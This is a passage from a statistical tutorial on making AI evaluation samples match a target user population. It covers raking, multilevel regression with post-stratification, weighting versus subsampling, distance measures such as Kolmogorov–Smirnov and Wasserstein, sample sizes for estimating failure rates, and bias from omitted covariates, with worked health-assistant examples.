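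Dropping a sparse cell is different because it removes those people from the target population. Jia and colleagues write in the main text that they merged cells with fewer than five people into the nearest compatible cell, but in the appendix that they excluded those cells. Rounding can also remove small groups from a proportional sample unintentionally. In Jia and colleagues' other sample, five people aged 18–34 whose gender is listed as "other" formed a cell large enough to keep, but its target count of 0.44 rounded to zero.

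Li and colleagues fill shortages with people drawn at random from the rest of the pool. This keeps the sample at its planned size, but the replacements come mostly from the plentiful groups. An evaluator who does this should recompute the cell shares, since the sample no longer matches the target exactly.

Raking, the repeated adjustment that Zou used for her survey, works when the evaluator knows only the separate distribution of each trait, or has too few cases to match every combination. Suppose the health company's log is 50% younger women, 30% younger men, 10% older women and 10% older men. The company knows that 60% of its users are under 45 and 50% are women, but it doesn't know the share in each combination of age and gender.

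The company starts with age. Younger users are 80% of the log and should be 60%, so it multiplies their weights by 0.75. Older users are 20% and should be 40%, so it multiplies theirs by 2. Women are now 57.5% of the weighted log, so it multiplies the women's weights by 50/57.5 and the men's by 50/42.5. That corrects the sex mix but pushes the younger share down to 59.1%, so the company adjusts age again, then sex, and continues until the changes are negligible:

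| Cell | Log | After fitting age | After fitting sex | Final | Actual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 45 | 50% | 37.5% | 32.6% | 33.0% | 20% |
| Men under 45 | 30% | 22.5% | 26.5% | 27.0% | 40% |
| Women 45 and over | 10% | 20.0% | 17.4% | 17.0% | 30% |
| Men 45 and over | 10% | 20.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 10% |

The age and sex distributions now each match those of the actual users, but the combinations of age and sex are still far off. Raking multiplies the weights of a whole age group or a whole sex by the same number, so it preserves the association between age and sex in the log. In the log, women are a larger share of younger users than of older ones, and they still are after raking. Among the company's actual users, women are a larger share of the older ones. If the failure rate is 20% for older women and 5% for everyone else, the raked estimate is 7.5%, which is closer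 to the true 9.5% than the log's 6.5% but still two percentage points too low.

Raking works well when the association in the log is roughly right and only the separate shares are off. That was the case for NVIDIA's dataset, where weights between 0.91 and 1.09 were enough to reduce the distance from 0.0181 to 0.0073. Raking would also have suited Li and colleagues, who drew from Census records, which contain the real association between age and education among Americans. They multiplied each study's separate shares, which removed the association. Raking the records to those shares would have kept it. The participants in a study needn't resemble Americans in general, but the Census pattern is probably a better guess than no association.

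A third remedy, **multilevel regression with post-stratification**, keeps all the cells. The researcher fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome from people's traits, uses it to estimate the average in every cell, including the empty ones, and then post-stratifies those estimates. *Know your population and know your model* (Kennedy and Gelman, 2019) explains the method for psychologists, who often have to generalise from students or online volunteers.

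What makes the model useful for sparse cells is partial pooling, which draws each cell's estimate towards the value that the other cells suggest. In a simple version,

estimate = λm + (1 − λ)μ, where λ = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Here m is the average over the cell's n cases, μ is the value predicted for the cell from the rest of the data, τ² is the variance of the true averages between cells, and σ² is the variance of individual grades within a cell. Suppose that cells typically have a failure rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between cells, so that τ² is 0.0025 and σ² is about 0.09. If two of the four users in a cell got a failed reply, the raw failure rate is 50%, but λ is only 0.1, so the estimate is 14%. If 200 out of 400 replies had failed, λ would be 0.92 and the estimate about 47%. The cell's own data get more weight as the cell grows, and the estimate for an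 empty cell depends entirely on data from the other cells.

Kennedy and Gelman demonstrate the method on 8,665 Americans who took a personality test online. Of these, 34% were men, compared with 49% of the population, and 60% were aged 13–25, compared with about 20%. A sample this lopsided can still work if it includes some people of every kind. Kennedy and Gelman warn against using a sample of undergraduates to estimate an effect that is likely to differ between the young and the elderly, and they doubt the method would help much with a sample of around 50 people. In either case, the estimate would come mostly from the model's assumptions.

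The method has two practical drawbacks for an AI developer. It requires the population count for every combination of traits, which raking does not. It also produces an estimate rather than an evaluation set, so the developer must fit a new model for each kind of failure and each system tested. A matched subsample or a set of weights can be reused for all of them.

Evaluators with many covariates can also group users by propensity score instead of crossing the covariates. Rubin and Rosenbaum balanced 74 covariates of heart patients with five propensity-score classes. Crossing those covariates, even with two categories each, would have made more cells than there are people on Earth. The choice of covariates still matters. In the simulations in *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences*, bias did not fall, and could rise, unless the score included a variable strongly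 related to both the outcome and group membership. For a log, such a variable is a trait that affects both how often replies fail and how likely a user is to be in the log.

### Discarding cases or weighting them

The cell with the fewest users relative to its target share limits the size of a matched subsample. A subsample of size n needs n × P_j users from cell j, where P_j is that cell's target share. If the log has c_j users in the cell, n cannot exceed c_j / P_j. The maximum n is therefore the smallest value of c_j / P_j across all cells.

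In the invented example with two age bands, the 8,000 younger users would allow a matched sample of 8,000 / 0.6 = 13,333 users, but the 2,000 older users limit it to 2,000 / 0.4 = 5,000. The largest matched sample therefore contains all 2,000 older users and 3,000 of the younger ones. The company has to discard the other 5,000 younger users, half of its log.

Weighting keeps everyone. The post-stratification weights are 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 for a younger user and 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 for an older one. The weighted sample is less precise than 10,000 equally weighted users would be, because a fifth of the people carry 40% of the weight. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size measures the loss:

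effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights sum to 10,000, and their squares sum to 8,000 × 0.5625 + 2,000 × 4 = 12,500. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000² / 12,500 = 8,000, compared with 5,000 for the matched subsample. By this measure, subsampling loses three-eighths of the information that weighting keeps.

These weights are fairly uneven by polling standards. Song and Hong report that South Korea's rules for election polls only allow weighting ratios between 0.7 and 1.5 for sex, age group and region, so the weight of 2 would be too high. Very large weights make an estimate depend on a few people, so anything unusual about those people, including a wrong label, counts many times.

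Kish's formula also assumes that grades vary equally in every cell, which is seldom true when the grades are pass or fail. If a fraction p of replies fail, the variance of the grades is p(1 − p). A failure rate of 5% for younger users gives a variance of 0.0475, and a rate of 15% for older users gives 0.1275. At those rates, the weighted estimate is about as precise as a matched subsample of 6,400, not the 8,000 that the formula gives. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 2,000 older users, whom both methods keep, so the extra younger users add less precision than the formula implies. They would add more than it implies if grades varied more for younger users than for older ones.

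With narrower bins, matching discards more data and the estimate becomes less precise. In the version of the example with 400 users aged 65 and over, who should make up 20% of the sample, splitting the older band reduces the largest matched subsample from 5,000 to 2,000. The 95% margin of error rises from about 0.7 percentage points to 1.2. Weighting the whole log on the same three bands, with weights of 0.75, 1.25 and 5, gives a margin of about 0.9 points. Either increase is probably worth accepting, since the two-band estimate was 1.2 points too low. But one or two more splits could leave the matched subsample too small to be useful, while weighting the whole log still gave an acceptable margin.

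Discarding makes more sense when running or grading each case is expensive. Suppose clinicians have to grade the replies and the company can afford 1,000. If it draws 1,000 users at random from the log, it gets about 800 younger and 200 older ones, and weighting them gives an effective sample size of 800. If it draws 600 younger and 400 older users instead, it gets an effective sample size of 1,000 for the same money.

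*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) shows that drawing in the target proportions gives the most precise estimate for a fixed grading budget when grades vary equally within every cell. When they don't, the best plan draws from each cell in proportion to its share times the standard deviation of its grades, then weights the results back to the target shares. With failure rates of 5% for younger users and 15% for older users, that means drawing about 480 younger and 520 older users. The squared error is about 6% lower than with 600 and 400. Most evaluators could reasonably forgo this small gain, since the plan requires guessing the failure rates in advance.

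A company with a cheap automated grader and a limited supply of clinicians can run the grader on all 10,000 users and weight the results, then draw a matched subsample of 1,000 for the clinicians to grade. The clinicians' grades would also show whether the automated grader makes more mistakes for one age group than for the other, which reweighting would not correct.

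## Choosing a sample size with distributional distances

A log usually allows a much larger matched subsample than a company can afford to grade, so the evaluator needs another way to choose the sample size. One common method is to enlarge the sample until the measured distance between its demographics and the target population's is small. The resulting size depends on the distance measure and on how the evaluator draws the sample. A sample that passes this test can still be far too small to measure a failure rate.

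### Three distances on one age table

Suppose a health company's users have the age mix in the second column below, and the company has drawn three samples. Average ages in neighbouring bands differ by 15 years.

| | Users | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 25% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 30–44 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| 45–59 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| 60–74 | 15% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
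| Total variation distance | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein distance | | 2.25 years | 0.75 years | 1.5 years |

Total variation distance, the measure used earlier for the Korean personas, is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. In sample A, the youngest band is five percentage points too large and the oldest is five points too small, so the distance is (0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.05.

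The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two running totals. Among the users, 25% are under 30, 60% are under 45 and 85% are under 60. In sample C, these figures are 30%, 60% and 90%, so the KS statistic is 0.05. The total variation distance for sample C is twice as large because it adds the surpluses in two separate age bands.

The one-dimensional Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. In sample B, 5% of people are one 15-year band too young, so the distance is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 years. In sample A, 5% of people are three bands too young, so the distance is 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 years. Samples A and B score the same on the other two measures.

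The most useful measure depends on how the failure rate varies with age. Suppose the failure rates in the four bands, from youngest to oldest, are 5%, 8%, 11% and 14%. The true overall rate is then 8.9%, and samples A, B and C give estimates of 8.45%, 8.75% and 8.6%. The errors of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.30 percentage points are proportional to the Wasserstein distances because the failure rate rises by 0.2 points with each year of age. If the failure rates were 14%, 5%, 14% and 5% instead, sample C would have the largest error, 0.9 points, and the errors would be proportional to total variation distance.

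Each distance therefore limits the error that a wrong mix can cause. The error is at most the total variation distance multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates among the cells. If those rates differ by 10 points, a distance of 0.05 can shift the overall rate by at most half a point. The error is also at most the Wasserstein distance multiplied by the steepest change in the failure rate per year of age. If the failure rate only rises or only falls with age, the KS statistic can replace the total variation distance in the first limit. These limits all assume that the people sampled within each cell represent the rest of that cell.

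### Units, scale and order

Wasserstein distance has the units of the variable, so 2.25 years becomes 27 months if the evaluator records ages in months. To compare a distance in age with one in message length, the evaluator has to divide each by a measure of that variable's spread, such as the standard deviation. The users' ages in the table have a standard deviation of about 15 years, so 2.25 years is about 0.15 standard deviations.

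Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, scaled a Wasserstein distance in a similar way. They turned answers from an international survey into synthetic data for training language models on the values of different countries. To check whether people within a country still differed as much in the synthetic data, they compared the distribution of distances between pairs of respondents with the same distribution in the survey. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions averaged 0.051, which they interpret as a mismatch of about 5% of the average distance between two respondents.

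The KS statistic has no units and depends only on the order of the values. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to pick representative juries and test cases, illustrates this with the populations {1, 10, 12, 100} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. Sampling the middle two numbers gives the same KS statistic in both. This suits very uneven quantities such as conversations per user, because a few extreme users cannot dominate the result. But if those users cause many of the failures, the evaluator may want a measure that accounts for how large their values are.

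Total variation distance has no units either, but it depends on the bins. Splitting a bin can raise the distance but never lower it. If the bins were exact birth dates, the distance between a sample of 1,000 and a large user base would be more than 0.9, because the sample would contain nobody born on most days. Two total variation distances are therefore comparable only if they use the same bins. Wide bins can lower the KS statistic too, by hiding a larger gap that falls inside a bin.

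The KS statistic and the ordinary Wasserstein distance make little sense for unordered categories such as province or language. An evaluator could number the provinces alphabetically and compute both, but renaming a province could change the results. Total variation distance works for any categories, but it ignores order even where order matters, which is why it was the same for samples A and B.

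### Several covariates at once

The sample in the earlier example has the right share of each age group and each sex but too few older women. Its total variation distance is zero for age and for sex separately, but 0.20 across the four combinations of age and sex.

Measuring the joint distribution directly takes much more data. Even a random sample is some distance from its population, because chance shifts each cell's share slightly, and these errors add up as the number of cells grows. For a random sample of n people from a population with J equally large cells, the average total variation distance is about √((J − 1) / (2πn)). To bring the average down to 0.05, the evaluator needs about 1,500 people for 24 cells and 13,000 for 204 cells. Ten yes/no traits create 1,024 cells, which require about 65,000 people, and each further yes/no trait doubles that number.

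*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) reviews this problem and reports that the number of samples needed to estimate total variation distance, and several versions of Wasserstein distance, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Wasserstein distance is also harder to apply to mixed traits, because the evaluator must decide how many years of age equal a difference in sex or education.

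Their alternative measures the largest difference in any subgroup's share between the two distributions. A subgroup can be defined by any number of the traits, such as all women, or women over 60 with a degree. The data needed for this measure grow only linearly with the number of traits. With ten yes/no traits there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 subgroups, since each trait can be yes, no or unspecified. A standard probability bound shows that about 2,900 random draws are enough to keep every subgroup's share within five percentage points of its target, with 95% probability. This is far fewer than 65,000 because small errors in many cells no longer add up. However, a sample could meet this standard and still completely omit a subgroup that makes up 2% of users.

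### Enlarging the sample until the distance is small

The usual procedure for choosing a sample size from a distance is a simulation:

1. Choose the covariates, the distance and a range of sample sizes, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800.
2. Draw many samples of each size from the population data and compute each sample's distance from the whole.
3. Plot the average distance and a high percentile, such as the 95th, against the sample size.
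4. Choose the smallest size at which the high percentile is below a threshold, or the size at which the curve seems to level off.

The high percentile matters because the evaluator will use only one sample, which may be unluckier than average.

For simple random draws and one ordered covariate, the evaluator can skip the simulation. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with a constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, limits the probability that a sample of n independent draws has a KS statistic above d:

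probability ≤ 2e^(−2nd²)

Setting d to 0.05 and the probability to 5% gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so 738 draws are enough. A gap of 0.10 needs only 185 draws, while a gap of 0.02 needs 4,612. The draws must be independent, which 738 turns from 50 users would not be.

The inequality holds for any age mix and any number of users. It does not depend on the AI system, the failure rate or whether age affects the replies. A company that plots the KS statistic of its own users' ages will get nearly the same curve as every other company, and will learn little about its own evaluation.

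Stopping when the distance falls below a threshold is better than stopping when it seems to plateau. The distance of a random sample typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the sample halves the distance. The curve keeps falling, but it looks flat towards the right of a plot because the early drop is so large.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* bases its sample size partly on a curve of this kind. The researchers compared human writing with text from language models in five registers (types of language use, such as news and spoken conversation). For each register, they repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of human texts and measured the distance between them on 67 linguistic features, using squared maximum mean discrepancy. The distance dropped sharply between 50 and 400 texts, then fell more slowly. They chose 600 as a compromise between sampling error and computing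 time.

For two random sets of n texts, this squared distance is on average proportional to 1/n, so it falls by seven-eighths between 50 and 400 texts whatever the texts are like. If the plot had started at 400 texts, the sharp drop would have appeared between 400 and 3,200. The researchers' better reason for accepting 600 was that human texts differed much less from each other than from the models' texts, so sampling error was small compared with the differences they wanted to measure. The spoken corpus also limited the sample size, since it has about 1,200 texts and two separate sets of 600 use all of them.

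### Picking the best of many draws

After settling on 600 texts, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of that size and kept the one with the smallest total Wasserstein distance from the full corpus across the six linguistic dimensions. These dimensions measure aspects of style, such as how narrative or persuasive a text is. The researchers used Wasserstein distance here because the time needed to compute maximum mean discrepancy grows with the square of the number of texts.

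This is a form of rerandomization, which *WHOMP* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) describes as a way to divide trial participants into groups. The experimenter draws random splits until one has an imbalance below a chosen limit. Xu and Strohmer object that experimenters often set the limit by hand, and that the usual measures of imbalance compare averages and miss other differences.

Keeping the best of many random draws improves the match, but that draw's distance is no longer evidence that the sample is large enough. The best of 1,000 draws typically has less than half the KS statistic of an average draw, about what an average sample five times as large would have. An evaluator could therefore make a sample of 100 match on age as closely as an average sample of 500 by drawing more times, but it would still contain only 100 people's results.

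Choosing the best draw also cannot bring back cases the evaluator has already excluded. Before drawing, the researchers removed the 5% of texts with the longest accompanying descriptions (3% in the spoken corpus), but they measured each sample's distance from the full corpus, including those texts. If the removed texts had an unusual style, even the best draw could only compensate with other texts. As a final check, they report an average difference in means below 0.06 standard deviations across the 67 features. An ordinary random sample of 600 would also have passed, since its average difference would be about 0.03.

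### Why stratified samples reach a small distance sooner

On the cells used for stratifying, a stratified sample differs from the target only because of rounding. Its distance from the target therefore becomes small at sample sizes where a random sample's distance is still large.

A sample can match the users' ages closely and still be too small to estimate a failure rate usefully. Suppose the company lines up its users by age, divides the line into ten equal groups and takes the middle person from each. The largest gap between the running totals is then 1/(2 × 10) = 0.05, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no other ten people do better. Random sampling needs 738 draws to reach that distance with 95% probability. In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues with a population of 972, twelve people chosen this way matched the age-like ranking about as well as an average random sample of 259.

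*PLURAL* is the fullest published example of choosing a sample size from a demographic distance. It draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Converting each person's answers took several language-model calls, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the smallest sample that would still represent each country.

They first chose the covariates. For each candidate trait or combination of traits, they calculated how much of the variance in people's answers to the values questions lay between the resulting groups, and weighed this against the number of groups and the amount of missing data. The 24 cells made by crossing sex, four age bands and three levels of education explained substantially more of the variance than sex and age alone, and finer combinations left too many sparse cells. This is a good way to choose covariates because it ties the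 matching to the answers the dataset is about.

Next, they used the survey's weights to calculate each cell's share of the national population. For each country, they simulated stratified samples with proportional shares at sizes from 50 to 500, with 10,000 samples at each size, and computed each sample's total variation distance from the national shares. In all 92 countries, the 99th percentile of these distances first fell below 0.05 at a size between 50 and 100, so they used 100 people per country. The released dataset covers 20 countries, for a total of 2,000 people.

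The simulated samples were stratified on the same 24 cells used to calculate the distance. With proportional allocation, rounding changes each cell's count by about a quarter of a person on average, as in Jia and colleagues' samples. Across 24 cells, this produces a total variation distance of about ½ × 24 × 0.25 / n = 3/n, where n is the sample size. The distance is 0.06 for 50 people, 0.05 for 60 and 0.03 for 100, so rounding alone can explain a required size between 50 and 100. The 10,000 repetitions add little information because stratified samples of the same size have nearly the same number of people in each cell. Simple random samples of 100 people would have an average distance of about 0.19 if the cells were equally large.

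As Agarwal and colleagues say, 100 people are enough to match each country's mix of sex, age and education, but they may not be enough to represent its values. If half of a country agrees with a statement, the share who agree in a random sample of 100 has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Stratifying narrows this margin only to the extent that the demographic cells predict people's answers. If the cells explain 5% of the variance in answers, 100 stratified respondents are about as informative as 105 random ones.

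### A matched sample can still be too small

The same problem arises with failure rates. Suppose the health company draws 100 users whose age and sex mix matches the target perfectly, and 5.2% of replies to the average user fail, as in the example with light and heavy users. The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 / 100) = 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the failure rate itself. If the company observes five failures, the exact 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Such a result is compatible with a good system and with one that fails seven times as often.

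Improving the demographic match would hardly help. If failure rates differ by 10 points between the best and worst cells, a total variation distance of 0.05 causes an error of at most half a point. At this sample size, random variation in who is drawn within each cell causes far more error than the remaining mismatch. To reduce the margin to one point, the company needs about 1,900 users, however well the first 100 matched.

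A sample of 738 users guarantees a KS statistic of at most 0.05, but measuring rare failures takes many more users. The next table shows how many failures an evaluator can expect among 738 users, and how many users would give a margin of error of one-fifth of the failure rate.

| True failure rate | Expected failures among 738 users | Users needed for a margin of one-fifth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
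| 20% | 148 | 384 |
| 5.2% | 38 | 1,750 |
| 1% | 7 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 96,000 |
| 0.012% | 0.09 | 800,000 |

The last row uses the failure rate of 12 in 100,000 from the description of OpenAI's method. At that rate, a sample of 738 would contain no failures about 92% of the time. Seeing none would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.4%, more than 30 times the true rate. Even with 100,000 replies and 12 observed failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 21 in 100,000.

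Results for subgroups are less precise than the overall result. In a matched sample of 738 users from the age table, about 111 would be aged 60–74. If 14% of replies to them fail, the margin of error for that group is about 6.5 percentage points.

An evaluator should therefore choose the sample size from the precision the decision requires, using a rough guess at the failure rate. If the cases are weighted, the precision depends on the effective sample size. The distance is still worth computing afterwards, because a large value can reveal a coding mistake, an empty cell or a poor draw.

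### Significance and effect size: SymptomAI's checks

Distances are also useful for checking whether the people with usable results resemble everyone else. *SymptomAI* had 13,917 participants who discussed their symptoms with the agent in the Fitbit app. The researchers could measure its accuracy only for the 1,228 who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and clinicians evaluated 517 of those cases. The paper reports these comparisons with the full study:

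| Covariate | Measure | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | D = 0.060 | 0.001 |
| Weight | D = 0.026 | 0.490 |
| Gender | V = 0.058 | below 0.001 |
| Illness category | V = 0.109 | below 0.001 |

D is the KS statistic. V is Cramér's V, which measures how much two groups differ across unordered categories, from 0 when their shares are identical up to 1. For two groups with n people in total, V = √(χ²/n). The chi-squared statistic, χ², is the sum over all counts of (observed − expected)²/expected, where the expected counts are those the groups would have if their shares were the same.

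The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both groups were random draws from one population. It depends on both the size of the difference and the number of people. The same age gap of 0.060 gives a p-value of about 0.0006 with 1,228 people, 0.06 with 517 and 0.87 with 100. A high p-value from a small sample is weak evidence of a good match. The result for weight is more informative, because a gap of about 0.04 would have been significant with 1,228 people.

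The paper describes the comparisons as a test of the "clinical evaluation subsample", which would mean the 517 cases that clinicians evaluated. But recalculating from the published figures shows that they fit the 1,228 much better:

| | Reported | With 1,228 people | With 517 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value for the age gap | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
| p-value for the weight gap | 0.490 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
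| χ² for gender | 50.2 | 55 | 13 |

Rounding and missing data could explain the remaining differences. The published tests therefore almost certainly compare everyone who reported a diagnosis with the full study, and give no direct result for the 517.

The demographic tables suggest the 517 would have done about as well. Women made up 75% of them, 77% of the 1,228 and 69% of the full study. The largest gap in the running totals of the ten-year age bands was 0.041 for the 517 and 0.054 for the 1,228. The main text describes the 517 as a random sample of those with a diagnosis, but the methods section says they were all the eligible cases when the clinicians' evaluation began. If most came from the study's first months, illnesses common later in the winter could be underrepresented.

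The differences in age and gender associated with diagnosis reporting are small but statistically significant, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that reporting "did not introduce detectable selection bias across demographics". A model they trained to predict who would report a diagnosis also suggests that the differences are small. Given one person who reported a diagnosis and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 59.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

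Cramér's V can make a difference look smaller than it is. Women were about 77% of participants who reported a diagnosis and 68% of those who didn't. This nine-point difference gives a V of only about 0.06 because few participants reported a diagnosis. If half had reported one, the same difference would have given a V of about 0.10. An evaluator should therefore report the shares alongside V. The effect on accuracy is probably minor here. If the agent were five points more accurate for women than for men, a sample with 77% women, instead of the 69% among all participants, would raise overall accuracy by 0.4 points.

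V has the opposite problem when there are many categories, because chance differences add up. The illness comparison used 391 categories, so chance alone would produce a χ² of about 390. The reported χ² is 553.73, which gives a V of 0.20 by the plain formula. The published 0.109 fits a corrected version that first subtracts the χ² expected by chance. Most participants had no diagnosis other than the agent's, so the illness categories are the agent's top diagnoses, and its mistakes affect this comparison.

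SymptomAI's other comparison, with the general population, shows that a large distance can have little effect on the result. The 1,509 people in its auxiliary study came from a general survey panel, and their illnesses differed considerably from those of the app users (V = 0.39). An automated grader marked a case as accurate if the agent's five most likely diagnoses included the reported one. In its main text, SymptomAI reports an accuracy of 77.7% for app users and 72.6% for the panel, and calls these similar.

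The paper's tables give the two figures the other way round, and the results by illness category add up to the figures in the tables, so the agent was probably more accurate for the panel. The 5.1-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The illness mix doesn't seem to explain it either. Weighting the agent's accuracy for app users in each of 12 broad illness categories by the panel's mix gives 72.4%, almost the same as the unweighted 72.6%. The mixes differed (digestive illnesses, for example, were 7% of the app users' cases and 15% of the panel's), and accuracy for app users ranged from 60% to 90% across the categories, but the gains and losses cancel out. A finer classification might give a different result.

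A more likely cause is that the two groups described their symptoms differently. Panel members filled in a structured questionnaire after being diagnosed, and the researchers rewrote their answers as conversations. The app users chatted freely, and some had been randomly assigned a less accurate version of the agent that did not conduct a symptom interview.

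## When matching on demographics removes bias

Matching on age and sex has the same limitation as weighting SymptomAI's results by illness. It gives the sample the right number of older women, but they may not be typical older women.

### The assumption

For each cell j, let P_j be the cell's share of the target population, as in the post-stratification formula. Let L_j be the rate at which the tested model's replies would fail across the cell's logged cases, and T_j the rate across all of the cell's cases in live use. Matching relies on the assumption that

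L_j = T_j for every cell j

Kennedy and Gelman call this an assumption of equivalence, meaning that after enough adjustment, the people outside the sample are like the people in it. If the cells combine age and sex, then for the assumption to hold, women aged 45 to 54 who consented to testing must get failed replies as often as all women of that age who use the system. They can differ in other ways, such as income, as long as those differences don't affect the failure rate. The assumption can hold for one kind of failure and not for another. For example, consenting users might get rude replies as often as everyone else but get wrong advice about drug doses less often because they take fewer drugs.

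On average over repeated draws, a matched sample gives the sum of P_j × L_j over all cells. The true rate is the sum of P_j × T_j. The bias is the difference between them:

bias = P₁(L₁ − T₁) + P₂(L₂ − T₂) + … + P_J(L_J − T_J)

*Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) derives the same expression for surveys where some people don't respond. If the respondents in each cell are a random sample of the people in it, every difference is zero and weighting removes all of the bias. Statisticians then call the missing data "missing at random", a confusing name because response rates can still vary greatly between cells.

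This formula does not include the log's cell shares or the number of cases, so drawing more cases from the same log does not change the bias.

### What an omitted covariate does

The differences between L_j and T_j usually come from an omitted covariate, something that affects the replies but plays no part in the matching. Suppose that requests to the health assistant are either simple or complex, and that each user makes one request. The bias is then the sum over cells of

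P_j × (a_j − b_j) × d_j

where a_j is the share of the cell's logged requests that are complex, b_j is the share of its live requests that are complex, and d_j is how much more often complex requests fail than simple ones. For a covariate with more than two values, the cell's term is P_j times the sum, over those values, of the difference in share multiplied by the failure rate. Both versions assume that a complex request in the log fails as often as a complex request in live use. If it doesn't, the logged requests differ in some further way, which adds its own error.

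In the invented example, users aged 45 and over are 20% of the log and 40% of the user base. Suppose that simple requests fail 2% of the time and complex ones 12%, whatever the user's age, and that people with complicated health problems are less willing to consent:

| | Complex requests in the log | Complex requests in live use | Failure rate in the log | Failure rate in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
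| Under 45 | 10% | 20% | 3% | 4% |
| 45 and over | 20% | 50% | 4% | 7% |

A plain average over the log gives 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 4% = 3.2%. Matching on age gives 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 4% = 3.4%. The true rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 7% = 5.2%. Matching removes only a tenth of the error, even though the matched sample has exactly the right share of each age group and any measure of its distance from the user base on these two groups would be zero.

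The bias formula gives the other nine-tenths. Younger users contribute 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.20) × 10 = −0.6 percentage points and older users 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.50) × 10 = −1.2 points, for a total of −1.8 points. The largest matched subsample from this log has 5,000 users and a margin of error of about half a point. The company would therefore report a range of roughly 2.9% to 3.9%, well below the true rate.

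Such an error cancels in a comparison of two models on the same matched sample only if both models have the same gap in failure rate between simple and complex requests. Suppose a new model fails on 6% of complex requests instead of 12%, and still on 2% of simple ones. Complex requests are 32% of live use but only 14% of the matched sample. The new model therefore lowers the live failure rate by 1.9 points, from 5.2% to 3.3%, but the matched sample shows an improvement of only 0.8 points. The test would understate the benefit of improving on complex requests, which is the work the developer most needs to do.

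### When matching makes the estimate worse

Matching can also move the estimate away from the truth. Suppose instead that complex requests make up 30% of younger users' requests in the log but 20% in live use, perhaps because younger people with complicated problems are keen to help with testing. For older users, the share is 40% in both. The failure rate for younger users is then 5% in the log and 4% in live use, while for older users it is 6% in both. The plain average is 5.2%, the matched estimate is 5.4% and the true rate is 4.8%.

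The next table sets this case beside the earlier one, and adds a case in which the users who consent are typical of their age groups:

| Users who consent | Plain average | Matched on age | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of their age group | 3.2% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Fewer complex requests at every age | 3.2% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| More complex requests among the young | 5.2% | 5.4% | 4.8% |

Matching raises the estimate by 0.2 points in every row. This removes all of the error in the top row and a tenth of it in the middle row, but increases it by half in the bottom row. The company would see only the first two columns of figures, and it could not tell from the size of the change which row applied.

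The plain average has two sources of error: the wrong age mix and unrepresentative users within each age group. The log has too few older users, whose requests fail more often, which makes the plain average 0.2 points too low in all three rows. In the bottom row, the surplus of complex requests among younger users also raises it by 0.6 points, so it is 0.4 points too high overall. Matching corrects only the age mix, which increases the error in that row from 0.4 to 0.6 points.

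Matching therefore helps if the two errors have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, it helps only if the error from the age mix is more than twice the size of the other. Little and Vartivarian note that adjusting for known characteristics is not guaranteed to reduce bias, though people often expect it to.

### Which covariates help

Age is a weak covariate in this example because it says little about whether a reply will fail. For a covariate with two groups, matching changes the plain average by

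(target share − log share) × (difference in failure rate between the groups)

where both shares are of the same group and the failure rates come from the log. For age in the middle row of the table, this is (0.4 − 0.2) × 1 point = 0.2 points. Complex requests are 12% of that log and 32% of live use, so the log is short of them by the same 20 percentage points. But their failure rate is ten points higher than that of simple requests, so matching on complexity would change the estimate by 2 points and give exactly 5.2%, even if the company ignored age altogether. It would need to know how common complex requests are in live use, which is harder to find out than users' ages.

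Matching on a covariate can change the bias only if the covariate is related both to the outcome and to whether a case is in the log. If users of one brand of phone consented more readily but got equally good replies, matching on phone brand would not reduce the bias. These relationships must also remain after accounting for the other covariates. For example, retirement might predict complex requests well but add little for an evaluator who already matches on narrow age bands.

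Little and Vartivarian also worked out how each kind of covariate affects precision, then checked the results by simulation. They divided people into ten cells, varied how strongly the chance of responding and the average outcome depended on the cell, and generated 1,000 samples for each setting. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in samples of 2,000 with a 52% response rate. The true average was 26.4.

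| Cells' relation to responding | Cells' relation to the outcome | Error without weights | Error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 7.02 | 0.42 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Strong | None | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Weak | None | 0.47 | 0.47 |

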